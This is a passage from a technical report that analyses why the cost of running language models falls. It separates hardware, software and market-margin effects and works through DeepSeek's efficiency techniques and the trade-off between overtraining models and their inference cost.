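The AIME difference may also have a technical cause. The comparison isolates margins only if open and closed models improve equally fast. If companies with closed models learned to train small models for mathematical reasoning sooner, their costs would have fallen faster than those of open-weight models, and the comparison would wrongly attribute this software progress to competition.

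Some direct evidence of competition comes from GPQA scores between 40% and 60%. The price of achieving these scores dropped suddenly across all models taken together, but not across open-weight models alone. Gundlach and colleagues interpret this difference as a market effect.

### How fast chips get cheaper

The 1.43x hardware figure seems to come from an error. Gundlach and colleagues assume that chip costs fall 30% a year, so they divide by 1/0.7, or 1.43. But their source, Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024), reports a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which lowers the cost of a given amount of computation by only 23%. Dividing by 1.3 instead raises the software estimates to 3.5x and 3.6x.

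Newer data shift the estimate in the opposite direction. Epoch AI calculated the performance per dollar of the AI chips that companies bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, weighting each chip by the amount spent on it. Performance per dollar rose 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Using that rate gives a software estimate of 3.1x on both benchmarks, so the paper's erroneous result happens to fall between the two corrected ones.

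Hardware improved unevenly around this average, however. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, and most of the price data come from those two years. If inference prices followed the newest chips, software would account for only about 2.4x a year of the price decline. But providers still ran many older chips, so the hardware behind the average price probably improved more slowly than the newest chips did.

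All these rates use peak arithmetic speed, which is often not the limit in inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and by communication between chips as well as by FLOP per second. On this measure, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6x, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Multiplying Epoch AI's 1.49x by the ratio of the two, about 1.8, would attribute 2.6x a year to hardware and leave only 1.7x to 1.8x for software. This is a rough upper bound on hardware's contribution, because Li published the result a year after the price data end and the ratio may not hold for earlier chips.

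| Hardware assumption | Hardware gain per year | Software, GPQA Diamond | Software, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar rises 30% (Rahman) | 1.30x | 3.5x | 3.6x |
| Chip costs fall 30% (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.43x | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| Average trend since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.49x | 3.1x | 3.1x |
| 2025 purchases compared with 2024 (Epoch AI) | 1.91x | 2.4x | 2.5x |
| Average trend adjusted for memory and communication (Li) | 2.6x | 1.7x | 1.8x |

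Savings from low precision are hard to assign to either hardware or software. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones scores the same at both precisions. A provider that moves a model from 8 bits to 4 therefore appears to have improved its software, even though the full saving depends on chips that support 4-bit arithmetic.

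*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* gives a much more extreme split, attributing 103.7% of the fall in costs to a productivity residual and −0.9% to chips. The residual is the part that the measured inputs don't explain, so it includes shrinking margins as well as software. The paper also argues that a price war drove the market from May 2024 onwards, which is hard to reconcile with treating the whole residual as technology. It sorts models into tiers by price and measures price changes within each tier, so a model that becomes cheap enough moves to a lower tier. The fits are also weak, with time explaining 19% of the variation in the cheapest tier and 3% in the most expensive.

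### Does the price of an open-weight model equal its cost?

The markup on open-weight models distorts the estimated trend only if it changes over time. If a provider always charges 50% more than its costs, its prices fall by the same factor each year as they would with no markup. The market for hosting open models was young in 2024, and if margins shrank as more providers entered, part of the 4.6x is due to competition. Scarcity would instead hide some technical progress by letting providers raise their markups, and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

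Providers also trade price against speed. Processing many requests together is cheaper but slower for each user. Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest price to limit the effect of speed on their comparison. A reader of their earlier analysis, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, objected that even the cheapest providers may be charging for speed. Gundlach and colleagues agreed, but hoped that always choosing the cheapest at least made the comparison consistent.

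In that earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues avoided the hardware adjustment by comparing mid-2025 prices for open models of different ages, so that old and new models ran on the same generation of chips. Grouping models by MMLU-Pro score gave a price decline of 7x to 28x a year, about 12x on average, while a regression on a wider range of models gave 3x to 4x. The first method used the cheapest models at each score level, and the regression used all models in a middle range of scores. The choice of models therefore affected the result more than the choice of hardware rate does in the later paper.

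They also found that input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning use mostly output tokens, so an average that weights input three times as heavily as output overstates how much their costs fell.

Open-weight models might also be a poor guide to the best technology. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts them about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. A constant lag does not affect the yearly rate, but an earlier Epoch AI study, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, found a lag of about a year in 2024. If open models were catching up over the period the price data cover, their costs fell faster than those of the technology as a whole. They were hardly behind at the cheap end, where in November 2025 they offered the lowest cost for most low and middling scores on GPQA Diamond. Closed models led mainly at the highest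 scores.

### Which models to count

Restricting the analysis to cost-efficient models affects the results more than any other choice in the paper. Among all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2x a year (interval 0.6x to 2.4x). Dividing by 1.43 to account for hardware gives 0.85x, which would mean software got slightly worse. The same calculation for AIME gives 1.9x.

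Gundlach and colleagues defend the restriction by noting that developers have many aims besides a cheap score on one benchmark. A model that answers quickly or writes good code may look inefficient at science questions, but it does not raise the minimum cost of answering them. This is a good argument when the question is what computation can achieve at its best. A company that wants to run thousands of AI researchers would also choose the most efficient model available.

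The restriction can also bias the estimated trend, though. A model qualifies only if it improves on every earlier one, which is easier when there are few of them. If technology stood still and developers kept releasing models with randomly varying costs, the lowest cost so far would still fall as more models came out, and the regression would count this as progress. Users would benefit from the fall, but developers could not count on it to continue at the same rate. The restriction also favours models that do unusually well on the particular benchmark, whether because they are good at its tasks or because their training data was contaminated.

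The true figure for runtime efficiency in general probably lies between the restricted and unrestricted results, and closer to the restricted one for a buyer who can choose freely. The size of the difference between the two results is a reason to treat 3x as an estimate for the best available models, not typical ones.

### Other measurements of the cost of a task

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measure the expected cost of a correct answer:

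**cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability of success**

A model that costs 10 cents an attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time has a cost-of-pass of 40 cents. The benchmark average uses the cheapest option for each problem among the available models and a human expert. Between May 2024 and February 2025, this average halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on the 2024 AIME, equivalent to declines of 24.5x and 3.2x a year.

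The 3.2x measures something different from the software estimate, although the two figures happen to match. When no model can solve a problem, its cost is the expert's fee, which is typically far more than the price of using a model. The average therefore falls mostly when a new model solves problems that previously needed a person. The average cost of an AIME problem was $14.01 with GPT-4o and an expert available, and $2.03 with o3-mini and an expert. Erol and colleagues found that removing all the reasoning models would undo most of the progress on AIME, while removing the cheapest models would make almost no difference. So on hard mathematics their trend reflects models becoming more capable more than a fixed capability becoming cheaper. The halving times also apply only to the part of the cost above a fitted floor, so the total fell more slowly.

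They also tested techniques that change how a finished model works on a problem. Taking the majority answer from three or four attempts never lowered the cost of a correct answer. Asking the model to estimate how many tokens it needs and then keep to that budget cut the cost by two-thirds on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by half on GPQA Diamond, but by only 0.2% on MATH-500. Savings like these come from software and need no new training, but they vary too much between tasks to produce a steady yearly rate.

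The decline is faster for programming tasks. On WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning problems for which a model writes and revises code, the cost of a given score halved about every two months between 2023 and 2025. That is 64x a year, though other ways of fitting the trend give 33x to about 150x. Matching GPT-4's score cost about 60 cents per task at first and later 0.14 cents with Llama 3.3 70B. These figures reflect changes in hardware and profit margins as well as software, and they follow only the cheapest model at each score. They also use 2025 prices for open models released earlier, which can exaggerate the early decline. The earlier FrontierMath comparison, at 5.2x a year, is at the slow end of the range of estimates.

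Gundlach and colleagues compare their software estimate with a measurement of energy use in another paper. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) ran small models on local hardware and divided their accuracy by the power they drew. The best combination in 2025, gpt-oss-120b on an Apple M4 Max, scored 5.3x higher than the best in 2023, Mixtral 8x7B on an Nvidia workstation card. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7.

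This 3.1x resembles the software estimate of about 3x a year only by coincidence. It is the ratio of the 2025 success rate (71.3%) to the 2023 rate (23.2%), so it covers two years and is equivalent to 1.8x a year. It does not measure how much less computation a newer model needs to reach the old score. It also has a ceiling, because a perfect score would be only 1.4x higher than 71.3%.

The energy results are more useful as evidence about hardware. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues divided accuracy by the energy used per query instead of by power, the total gain rose to 18x and the hardware part rose from 1.7x to 5.9x, because newer chips also finish sooner. Since changing the units roughly tripled the hardware estimate, relying on any single figure for chips, including the ones above, is risky.

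### The rising cost of the best model

While old capabilities became cheaper, the cost of running the best available model rose 3x to 18x a year. Gundlach and colleagues based this range on the models that set a record on each benchmark, and there were only seven of these for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the others. Some runs of SWE-bench Verified now cost thousands of dollars, and OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

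Inference can get cheaper while the cost of the best result rises, if each new record takes much more computation than the last. In the paper's example, inference becomes 10x cheaper but a slightly better score requires 100x as much computation, so the cost of the best result rises 10x. New models use more computation because they are larger and reason for longer.

Part of the apparent progress on benchmarks therefore comes from higher spending. To estimate how much, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the trend in scores with and without a control for cost. Among cost-efficient models, GPQA Diamond scores rose by 1.30 a year on the logit scale, but by only 0.68 at constant cost. Starting from 50%, a score would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. Controlling for cost reduced the trend by less than a fifth on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. The researchers suggest that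 reinforcement learning improved mathematics and programming in particular, without directly making the models more expensive to run.

Epoch AI considers the high cost of new capabilities temporary. If a difficult task costs $50,000 with the first model able to do it, a price decline of 10x a year brings that to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Later price cuts don't help much if someone needs the best model now, as a developer might to generate training data. Reinforcement learning requires many attempts at difficult tasks, so training costs may rise with the cost of running the best models.

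### Training and runtime rates in the same units

The conversion rule from the start of the report turns a training gain of k into a runtime gain between √k and k. To compare price trends with that runtime gain, we need to remove the effects of hardware and competition from them. Dividing the annual price decline by the 1.49x annual gain from chips removes hardware. For the estimates in *The Price of Progress*, the open-weight comparison also removes competition, leaving only software.

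| Estimate | What it measures | Rate per year | Halving time | Software gain at runtime, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining compute | 3x | 7.6 months | 1.7x to 3x |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training compute, gains shared by all developers | 3.5x | 6.6 months | 1.9x to 3.5x |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Training compute, by judgement | 10x | 3.6 months | 3.2x to 10x |
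| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | Cost of a benchmark run | 5.3x | 5.0 months | 3.1x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, AIME | Cost of a benchmark run | 11.7x | 3.4 months | 3.1x |
| Roodman | Cost per question | 13x | 3.2 months | Up to 8.7x |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token (median) | 50x | 2.1 months | Up to 34x |

*The Price of Progress* estimates software's contribution at 3.1x a year with Epoch AI's rate for chips and up to 3.6x with Rahman's. Pretraining gains would produce 1.7x to 3x, which leaves a gap of between 1.0x and 2.1x a year. Techniques that help only at runtime, post-training or shorter answers could explain that gap. If training efficiency as a whole improves 10x a year, there is no gap.

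Roodman's newer trend is faster, at 13x a year. Adjusting for chips reduces it to 8.7x, about 3 to 5 times the runtime gain that pretraining would predict, but this figure still includes the effect of competition. If margins shrank 2.5x a year, as the AIME comparison suggests, software would account for about 3.5x, which is again no more than twice the predicted gain. If margins shrank only 1.2x a year, as on GPQA Diamond, software would account for about 7.5x, more than a 3x training gain can explain however it is divided between parameters and data.

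The uncertainty in these figures is larger than the gap. With the paper's own hardware rate, the 90% interval for software runs from 1.5x to 6.8x on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4x to 7.9x on AIME, and these intervals don't include uncertainty about chips or margins. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price per parameter fell relatively little among high-quality open models, so most of the software saving seems to have come from using fewer parameters for each token.

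## DeepSeek: sparsity, low precision and serving software

Price trends show how fast inference gets cheaper, but not what engineers did to make it cheaper. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, publishes its models' parameters and detailed reports on how it built them. In 2025 it also released a day's throughput and cost figures for its servers. With this information, we can work out how much individual techniques save in models from DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September 2026). Only techniques that cut runtime costs by a larger factor than training costs can explain why runtime efficiency would improve faster than training efficiency.

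### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, the chip can process all the prompt's tokens at once. In decoding, the model generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

On every pass through the model, the chip has to fetch the parameters from its memory. In prefill it fetches them once and uses them for thousands of tokens, but in decoding it fetches them again for each new token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for one chip and short texts:

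**time per pass = max(p × N / B, 2 × N × b / C)**

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the bytes the chip can fetch per second, b the number of requests it handles together and C its FLOP per second. The first term is the time to fetch the parameters and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the slower of the two determines the speed.

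An Nvidia H100 can fetch 3.3 terabytes from memory and do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit parameters, fetching the parameters takes 4.8 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle 99.7% of the time. If the chip handles a second request in the same pass, it reuses the parameters already fetched, and the cost per token halves. Adding requests keeps lowering the cost per token until fetching and arithmetic take equally long, at about 300 requests. With the chip at $2 an hour, a million tokens would cost about $2.70 for one request at a time and less than a cent for 300.

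Real systems do much worse than this. Large models run on several chips that must exchange results at every layer, and customers will pay more for faster answers, which require smaller batches. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B uses about 17% of the achievable arithmetic speed when generating output and probably 50% or more when processing input, which would explain why output tokens often cost about three times as much as input tokens. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test with vLLM, an open-source serving program, in which increasing simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6.

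Pretraining gains nothing from this kind of batching, because it already processes many tokens together (up to 75.5 million per step for DeepSeek-V4-Flash). Reinforcement learning does benefit, because the model has to generate many answers during training. Cheaper decoding therefore also lowers part of the cost of training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on post-training as on pretraining for that model.

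### Mixture of experts

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Most of its parameters belong to experts, which are small networks within the model's layers, and a router sends each token to a few of them. By the 2N rule, a token takes 74 billion FLOP, compared with 1.3 trillion if the model used all its parameters.

Training also skips the unused experts, which cuts its compute by the same factor of 18. That factor overstates the gain, because a model that used all 671 billion parameters would be more capable. Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage over an ordinary transformer at about 2x. Either way, a mixture of experts does little to widen the gap between training and inference efficiency.

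Sparsity also makes batching harder. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 256 routed experts in each layer and picks six for each token. By Erdil's formula for random routing, a batch of 100 requests would use 91% of the experts. The chip would have to fetch almost all the parameters, yet each expert would process only two or three tokens. Giving every expert 300 tokens would require a batch of about 13,000 requests.

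DeepSeek spreads the experts over many chips, a method known as expert parallelism. Each chip fetches only the few experts it holds and receives tokens for them from requests across the whole cluster. Adding servers can therefore increase the output of each server, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains.

*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) calculates the cost of running DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3. On a small system, a million output tokens cost $9.41, even when 100 users share the chips and each gets only 6 tokens per second. On a 96-chip cluster with expert parallelism, they cost $0.26, or 36x less. But a provider needs enough customers to fill the cluster, and one that already has them can't make the same saving again.

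### Attention memory

Batching doesn't help with fetching the KV cache. This cache stores the keys and values of each earlier token, which attention uses, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Each request has its own cache, so a larger batch means more cache for the chip to fetch.

Long texts make this expensive. Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, stores about 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens, the chip must fetch 36 gigabytes to generate the next token, which costs about $6 per million output tokens at Erdil's prices.

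DeepSeek-V3 needs only about 60 kilobytes per token, which lowers that cost to about $1. It uses multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed vector per token in each layer instead of separate keys and values for every part of the attention mechanism. But this method requires more arithmetic during decoding, and Erdil finds that attention arithmetic can become the bottleneck when the text is only 10,000 tokens long.

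Pretraining processes all the tokens of a text together and so needs no cache. Compressing the cache therefore saves money only at runtime and in reinforcement learning.

Providers can also keep the cache after a request ends and reuse it when another request starts with the same text. Coding agents benefit most, since they send the same instructions and files repeatedly. DeepSeek charges $0.003 per million cached input tokens for V4.1-Flash outside peak hours and $0.15 for uncached ones (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). An agent that reads the same 500,000 tokens from the cache 100 times would pay $0.15 instead of $7.50. Studies that use only the standard input price leave out this saving.

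### Sparse attention

Sparse attention reduces the arithmetic. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so the work for a whole text grows with the square of its length. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a small component, the indexer, to score the earlier tokens, and applies full attention only to the 2,048 that score highest. For the last token of a 128,000-token text, that is about 64 times fewer tokens than in ordinary attention. The indexer still scores every earlier token, but it does so with little arithmetic at 8-bit precision.

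DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model and trained it on another 944 billion tokens, about 6% of the number used to pretrain V3. Benchmark scores and user ratings stayed about the same. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it released the experimental version in September 2025. Sparse attention saves most on long texts, but the lower prices applied to short ones too, so the price cut doesn't directly measure the technique's value.

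Some of V4's layers compress every four tokens' cache entries into one and then select from the compressed entries. These layers alternate with others that compress every 128 tokens' entries into one and attend to all of the results. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), at a context length of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's FLOP per token and 10% of its cache, although it uses more parameters. V4-Flash needs 10% of the FLOP and 7% of the cache.

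These designs also reduce training compute, but by much less. DeepSeek starts V4's pretraining on texts of 4,000 tokens, where attention is a small share of the compute, and introduces sparse attention only when the texts reach 64,000 tokens. Sparse attention therefore widens the gap between savings in inference and savings in training, especially for agents that work through long texts.

Sparse attention may reduce capability. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026) points out that open-weight models fell further behind closed ones around the time their developers adopted it. This timing is weak evidence, because *DeepSeek-V3.2* had already described a widening gap in 2025, when most open models still used ordinary attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also listed too little spending on post-training as a cause.

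### Fewer bits per number

Quantization speeds up decoding mainly because smaller numbers take less time to fetch. Erdil modelled Llama 3 70B with its parameters at three levels of precision:

| Bits per parameter | Cost per million tokens | Tokens per second for each user | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.70 | 83 | 13 |
| 8 | $0.37 | 99 | 7 |
| 4 | $0.23 | 122 | 4 |

Going from 16 bits to 4 makes tokens 3x cheaper and 1.5x faster to generate. The second halving, from 8 bits to 4, saves less than the first, partly because the model's intermediate results stay at 16 bits.

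*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that DeepSeek lowered the cost of training V3 by doing much of the arithmetic at 8 bits. The number of FLOP did not change, so estimates of training compute efficiency exclude this saving. Inference prices reflect it, which makes runtime progress look faster by comparison.

With V4, DeepSeek moved the experts' parameters to 4 bits, but only in post-training. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, lists V4-Pro's published files at 865 gigabytes for 1.6 trillion parameters, or about 4.3 bits per parameter. The smaller format does not help pretraining, but it does help reinforcement learning, because the model writes its practice answers with 4-bit parameters. Current chips multiply 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than two 8-bit numbers, so for now the saving is in memory. DeepSeek expects that future chips could be a third more efficient at this mixed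 multiplication.

### Several tokens per pass

Speculative decoding makes better use of each fetch, because one pass of the large model can check several of the small model's draft tokens. The large model keeps the drafts before the first one it rejects and replaces that one. The method does not change the quality of the output. If each draft token has an independent probability α of acceptance and the small model drafts γ tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is

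**(1 − α^γ) / (1 − α)**

When α is 0.8, a typical value for the model pairs Erdil tested, four draft tokens yield about three tokens per pass, and an unlimited number of draft tokens would yield only five.

In Erdil's model, the benefit is mostly speed. Llama 3.1 405B speeds up from 35 to 71 tokens per second for each user, while its cost rises from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens. A provider can trade some of that speed for lower prices by running larger batches.

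DeepSeek's V3 and V4 have a built-in module that drafts one token further ahead, so each pass produces at most two tokens, or 1.8 on average if the model accepts 80% of the drafts. Drafting doesn't speed up pretraining, because the text already exists. The module slightly increases training compute, though *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) notes that DeepSeek also used the extra predictions to improve the model.

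### A day on DeepSeek's servers

In March 2025, DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of serving V3 and R1. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them from the cache, and 168 billion output tokens. Each server had eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At $2 per chip-hour, a server costs $16 an hour, which is enough to work out the cost of a token:

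| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per server | 73,700 | 14,800 |
| Tokens per hour per server | 265 million | 53 million |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.06 | $0.30 |
| R1's price per million tokens | $0.32 | $2.19 |
| Price divided by cost | 5.3x | 7.3x |

The input price averages the $0.14 charged for cached tokens and the $0.55 charged for the rest, and the output price follows from DeepSeek's revenue figure. Multiplying the two costs by the day's token counts gives about $87,100, almost exactly the $87,072 DeepSeek reported. At R1's prices, all these tokens would have brought in $562,027. DeepSeek's "theoretical" profit margin of 545% is the resulting profit divided by cost; as a share of revenue, it is 85%.

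Actual revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night, as 智东西 (2025) reported. The cost figure covers only chip rental, not research, staff or training. Even so, R1's list price was more than six times its computing cost, so the price could have fallen a long way without any technical progress. This is evidence against the assumption that the prices of open-weight models stay close to cost, at least for DeepSeek's own service in early 2025.

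DeepSeek's low cost depended partly on slow output. Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so each server was generating about 700 answers at once. In Erdil's model, serving V3 at 116 tokens per second, about five times as fast, costs $1.10 per million tokens, almost four times as much.

By these figures, decoding still used only about 7% of each chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic speed, at 74 billion FLOP per token. Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.788 million chip-hours, using about 16% of peak. (Both percentages leave out attention.) Training on a token takes three times as many FLOP as generating one, but at $2 per chip-hour it cost only $0.38 per million tokens, compared with $0.30 for generation. Serving software therefore had more room to improve than training software, but only by a factor of about 2.4.

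### From V3 to V4

The move from V3 to V4-Flash gives a direct comparison of training and runtime gains at one company. These figures use the 6ND and 2N approximations with the parameters active for each token:

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
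| Pretraining FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| FLOP per token at runtime | 74 billion | 26 billion | 98 billion |

Before post-training, V4-Flash scored higher than V3.2 on 17 of the 24 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, though it did worse on some coding and mathematics benchmarks. V3.2 has the same number of active parameters as V3 and had more training than V3. V4-Flash therefore roughly matched or beat V3.2 with at least 1.3x less pretraining compute and 2.8x less compute per token at runtime.

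Runtime efficiency improved more than training efficiency because DeepSeek overtrained V4-Flash, using about 2,500 tokens per active parameter compared with 400 for V3. DeepSeek credits better data and training methods as well as the new architecture, so not all of the gain comes from sparsity. The two models came out 16 months apart, so the runtime gain was about 2.2x a year. This is below the 3x that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for software, but the 2.2x figure excludes gains from sparse attention, 4-bit parameters and serving software. It also doesn't account for V4-Flash being the better model overall.

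Prices fell faster. V4-Flash cost $0.28 per million output tokens at launch, according to *DeepSeek v4*. That is 7.8x less than R1. Fewer active parameters account for a factor of 2.8, which leaves another factor of 2.8 for all the other techniques and a lower markup.

Those two are hard to separate because DeepSeek's prices also change for reasons that have little to do with the cost of computation. V4-Pro launched at $3.48 per million output tokens, and ChangeRadar's *DeepSeek* recorded a price of $0.87 in August 2026. That month DeepSeek announced price increases for its V4 models, as Moon reported in *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* (2026). By September V4-Pro cost $1.98, or $3.96 at peak times. DeepSeek reversed part of the increase for its Flash models in less than a month, cutting prices by up to 60%, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek宣布降价！最高降幅60%* (2026). V4.1-Flash,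 a larger model with 552 billion parameters, costs $0.60 off-peak, about twice V4-Flash's launch price.

### Faster software on the same chips

Serving software can make a trained model cheaper to run without new chips or changes to its parameters. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) describes several such systems. vLLM wastes less memory on gaps between caches, so more requests fit on a chip. Sarathi-Serve splits long prompts into pieces and processes them alongside decoding, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. DistServe runs prefill and decoding on separate chips so that one phase doesn't slow the other.

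DeepSeek measured the effect of one such change for V4. When experts are spread across many chips, sending tokens between chips takes time. DeepSeek's new program splits the experts into small groups and computes one group while the tokens for the next are in transit. It ran 1.50x to 1.73x as fast on ordinary inference as strong existing software that did not combine sending and computing, and up to 1.96x as fast on small batches.

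A single improvement of this size in a year would account for much of the difference between a 1.7x runtime gain from pretraining and the 3x software estimate. But it can't be repeated indefinitely, because no waiting time is left to remove once the transfers fully overlap with computation. Serving software also changes quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, part of the open benchmark InferenceX, notes that continual rebuilding and retesting can change which configuration is best.

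### Ceilings on optimisation

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that gains of this kind cannot compound for long. He guesses that engineers could make a slapdash first version perhaps 20x more efficient on a fixed set-up, and might still find another 3x after many months of work. But a chip can't use more than 100% of its arithmetic capacity, and a parameter can't take up less than one bit.

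DeepSeek's figures give a rough idea of how far away those limits are. Going from 7% to 100% of peak speed would be a 14x gain. Going from 8 bits to one would add at most another 8x, if chips could do 1-bit arithmetic eight times as fast and the model still worked as well. Together, these gains would be about 110x, equal to a little over four years of improvement at 3x a year. The practical limit is much closer. Erdil assumes chips sustain only 70% of peak speed, and most of V4's parameters are already in 4 bits.

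Other techniques also have limits. If attention is half the work for a token, removing it completely only doubles efficiency. Larger batches stop helping once arithmetic is the bottleneck, and the speedup from speculative decoding depends on how well a small model predicts the large model's output.

The main reply to Byrnes is that the set-up changes. When DeepSeek compressed the attention cache, arithmetic became the bottleneck on long texts, which made sparse attention worthwhile. V4's mixture of attention types then broke assumptions in standard cache-management software, so DeepSeek had to write its own. Changes to the model's design can also reduce the amount of work required, and the 100% limit on utilisation does not apply to those savings.

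Newer chips also lower inference costs. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares Nvidia's H200 with the GB300, in a system that connects 72 chips. At matched output speeds, R1 costs 4.5x to 8.1x less per token on the GB300, even though each GB300 chip costs 1.9x as much per hour. Part of that gain depends on software that can spread a model across 72 chips.

Byrnes agrees that this work never ends, but he thinks much of it only keeps utilisation from falling as hardware changes. Suppose new chips lower utilisation from 60% to 40% and engineers bring it back to 60%. Crediting the chips with their full speed and the engineers with a 1.5x software gain would count the same improvement twice. This is a strong objection to treating every serving optimisation as progress in runtime efficiency. It applies less to V4-Flash's lower active parameter count, which saves computation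 on both old and new chips.

The distinction matters for AI systems that improve software on a fixed stock of chips, because they could redesign models and tune serving programs but could not rely on new hardware to create more room for tuning. Byrnes thinks most of the 3x yearly software gain in inference comes instead from developers training small models on the outputs of ever better large ones.

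## Small models trained by large ones

A developer who expects heavy use of a model can make it cheaper to run by using extra compute in training, either to overtrain a small model or to distil a larger one (the teacher). Byrnes credits distillation with most of the software gain in inference. However, overtraining also produces small, capable models, and developers often combine the two.

### Overtraining

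Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated how far developers can trade training compute for inference compute without changing a model's performance. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, which reprints their figures, overtraining can cut compute per token by up to 5x (0.7 orders of magnitude) if developers use up to 16x (1.2 orders of magnitude) more training compute.

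Whether overtraining is worthwhile depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and expects to use 100 for inference. Overtraining to the limit raises training compute to 16 and lowers inference compute to 20, so the total falls from 101 to 36. If the lab expected to use only 10 units for inference, the total would rise from 11 to 18.

The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues explains why the trade has a limit. One part of a model's avoidable error shrinks with more parameters and the other with more text. If both exponents are 0.35, as in the earlier example, the two parts are equal in a compute-optimal model. Making the model s times smaller multiplies the first part by s^0.35, so the second part has to shrink to compensate. The text needed, as a multiple of the original amount, is

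**(2 − s^0.35)^(−1/0.35)**

| Reduction in model size (s) | Text needed | Training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2.5x | 1.25x |
| 3x | 6x | 2x |
| 5x | 57x | 11x |
| 7x | about 40,000x | about 6,000x |

At a reduction of about 7.2x, the first part alone equals the entire old error, so no amount of text is enough. The 5x row is fairly close to Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate of 16x.

Moderate overtraining takes little extra compute. In an example from *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), a developer expects a 13-billion-parameter model to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to the same quality instead saves 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of the total. By the 2N rule, the smaller model saves 2.4 × 10²² FLOP at runtime, so the longer training must use an extra 0.7 × 10²² FLOP. The runtime savings offset this after about 600 billion tokens.

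Small models are even more attractive in systems that try a problem several times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose one model solves a problem 30% of the time and a model half its size solves it 20% of the time. With the same compute, the smaller model can try twice, which gives it a 36% chance of succeeding at least once.

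*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) built this into a scaling law and fitted it to 106 models. With a fixed inference budget, the best model was much smaller, and trained on much more text, than the 20-to-1 rule implies. However, the models all had fewer than a billion parameters. Repeated attempts also help only if there is a way to recognise the correct answer. The paper found that overtrained models were harder to fine-tune, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

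More inference compute can also make up for less training compute. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model with a tenth of the training compute of another needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, 14 times as many as the 111,300 the other needed. The increase in inference compute was probably smaller, since models trained with less compute are usually smaller and use less compute per token.

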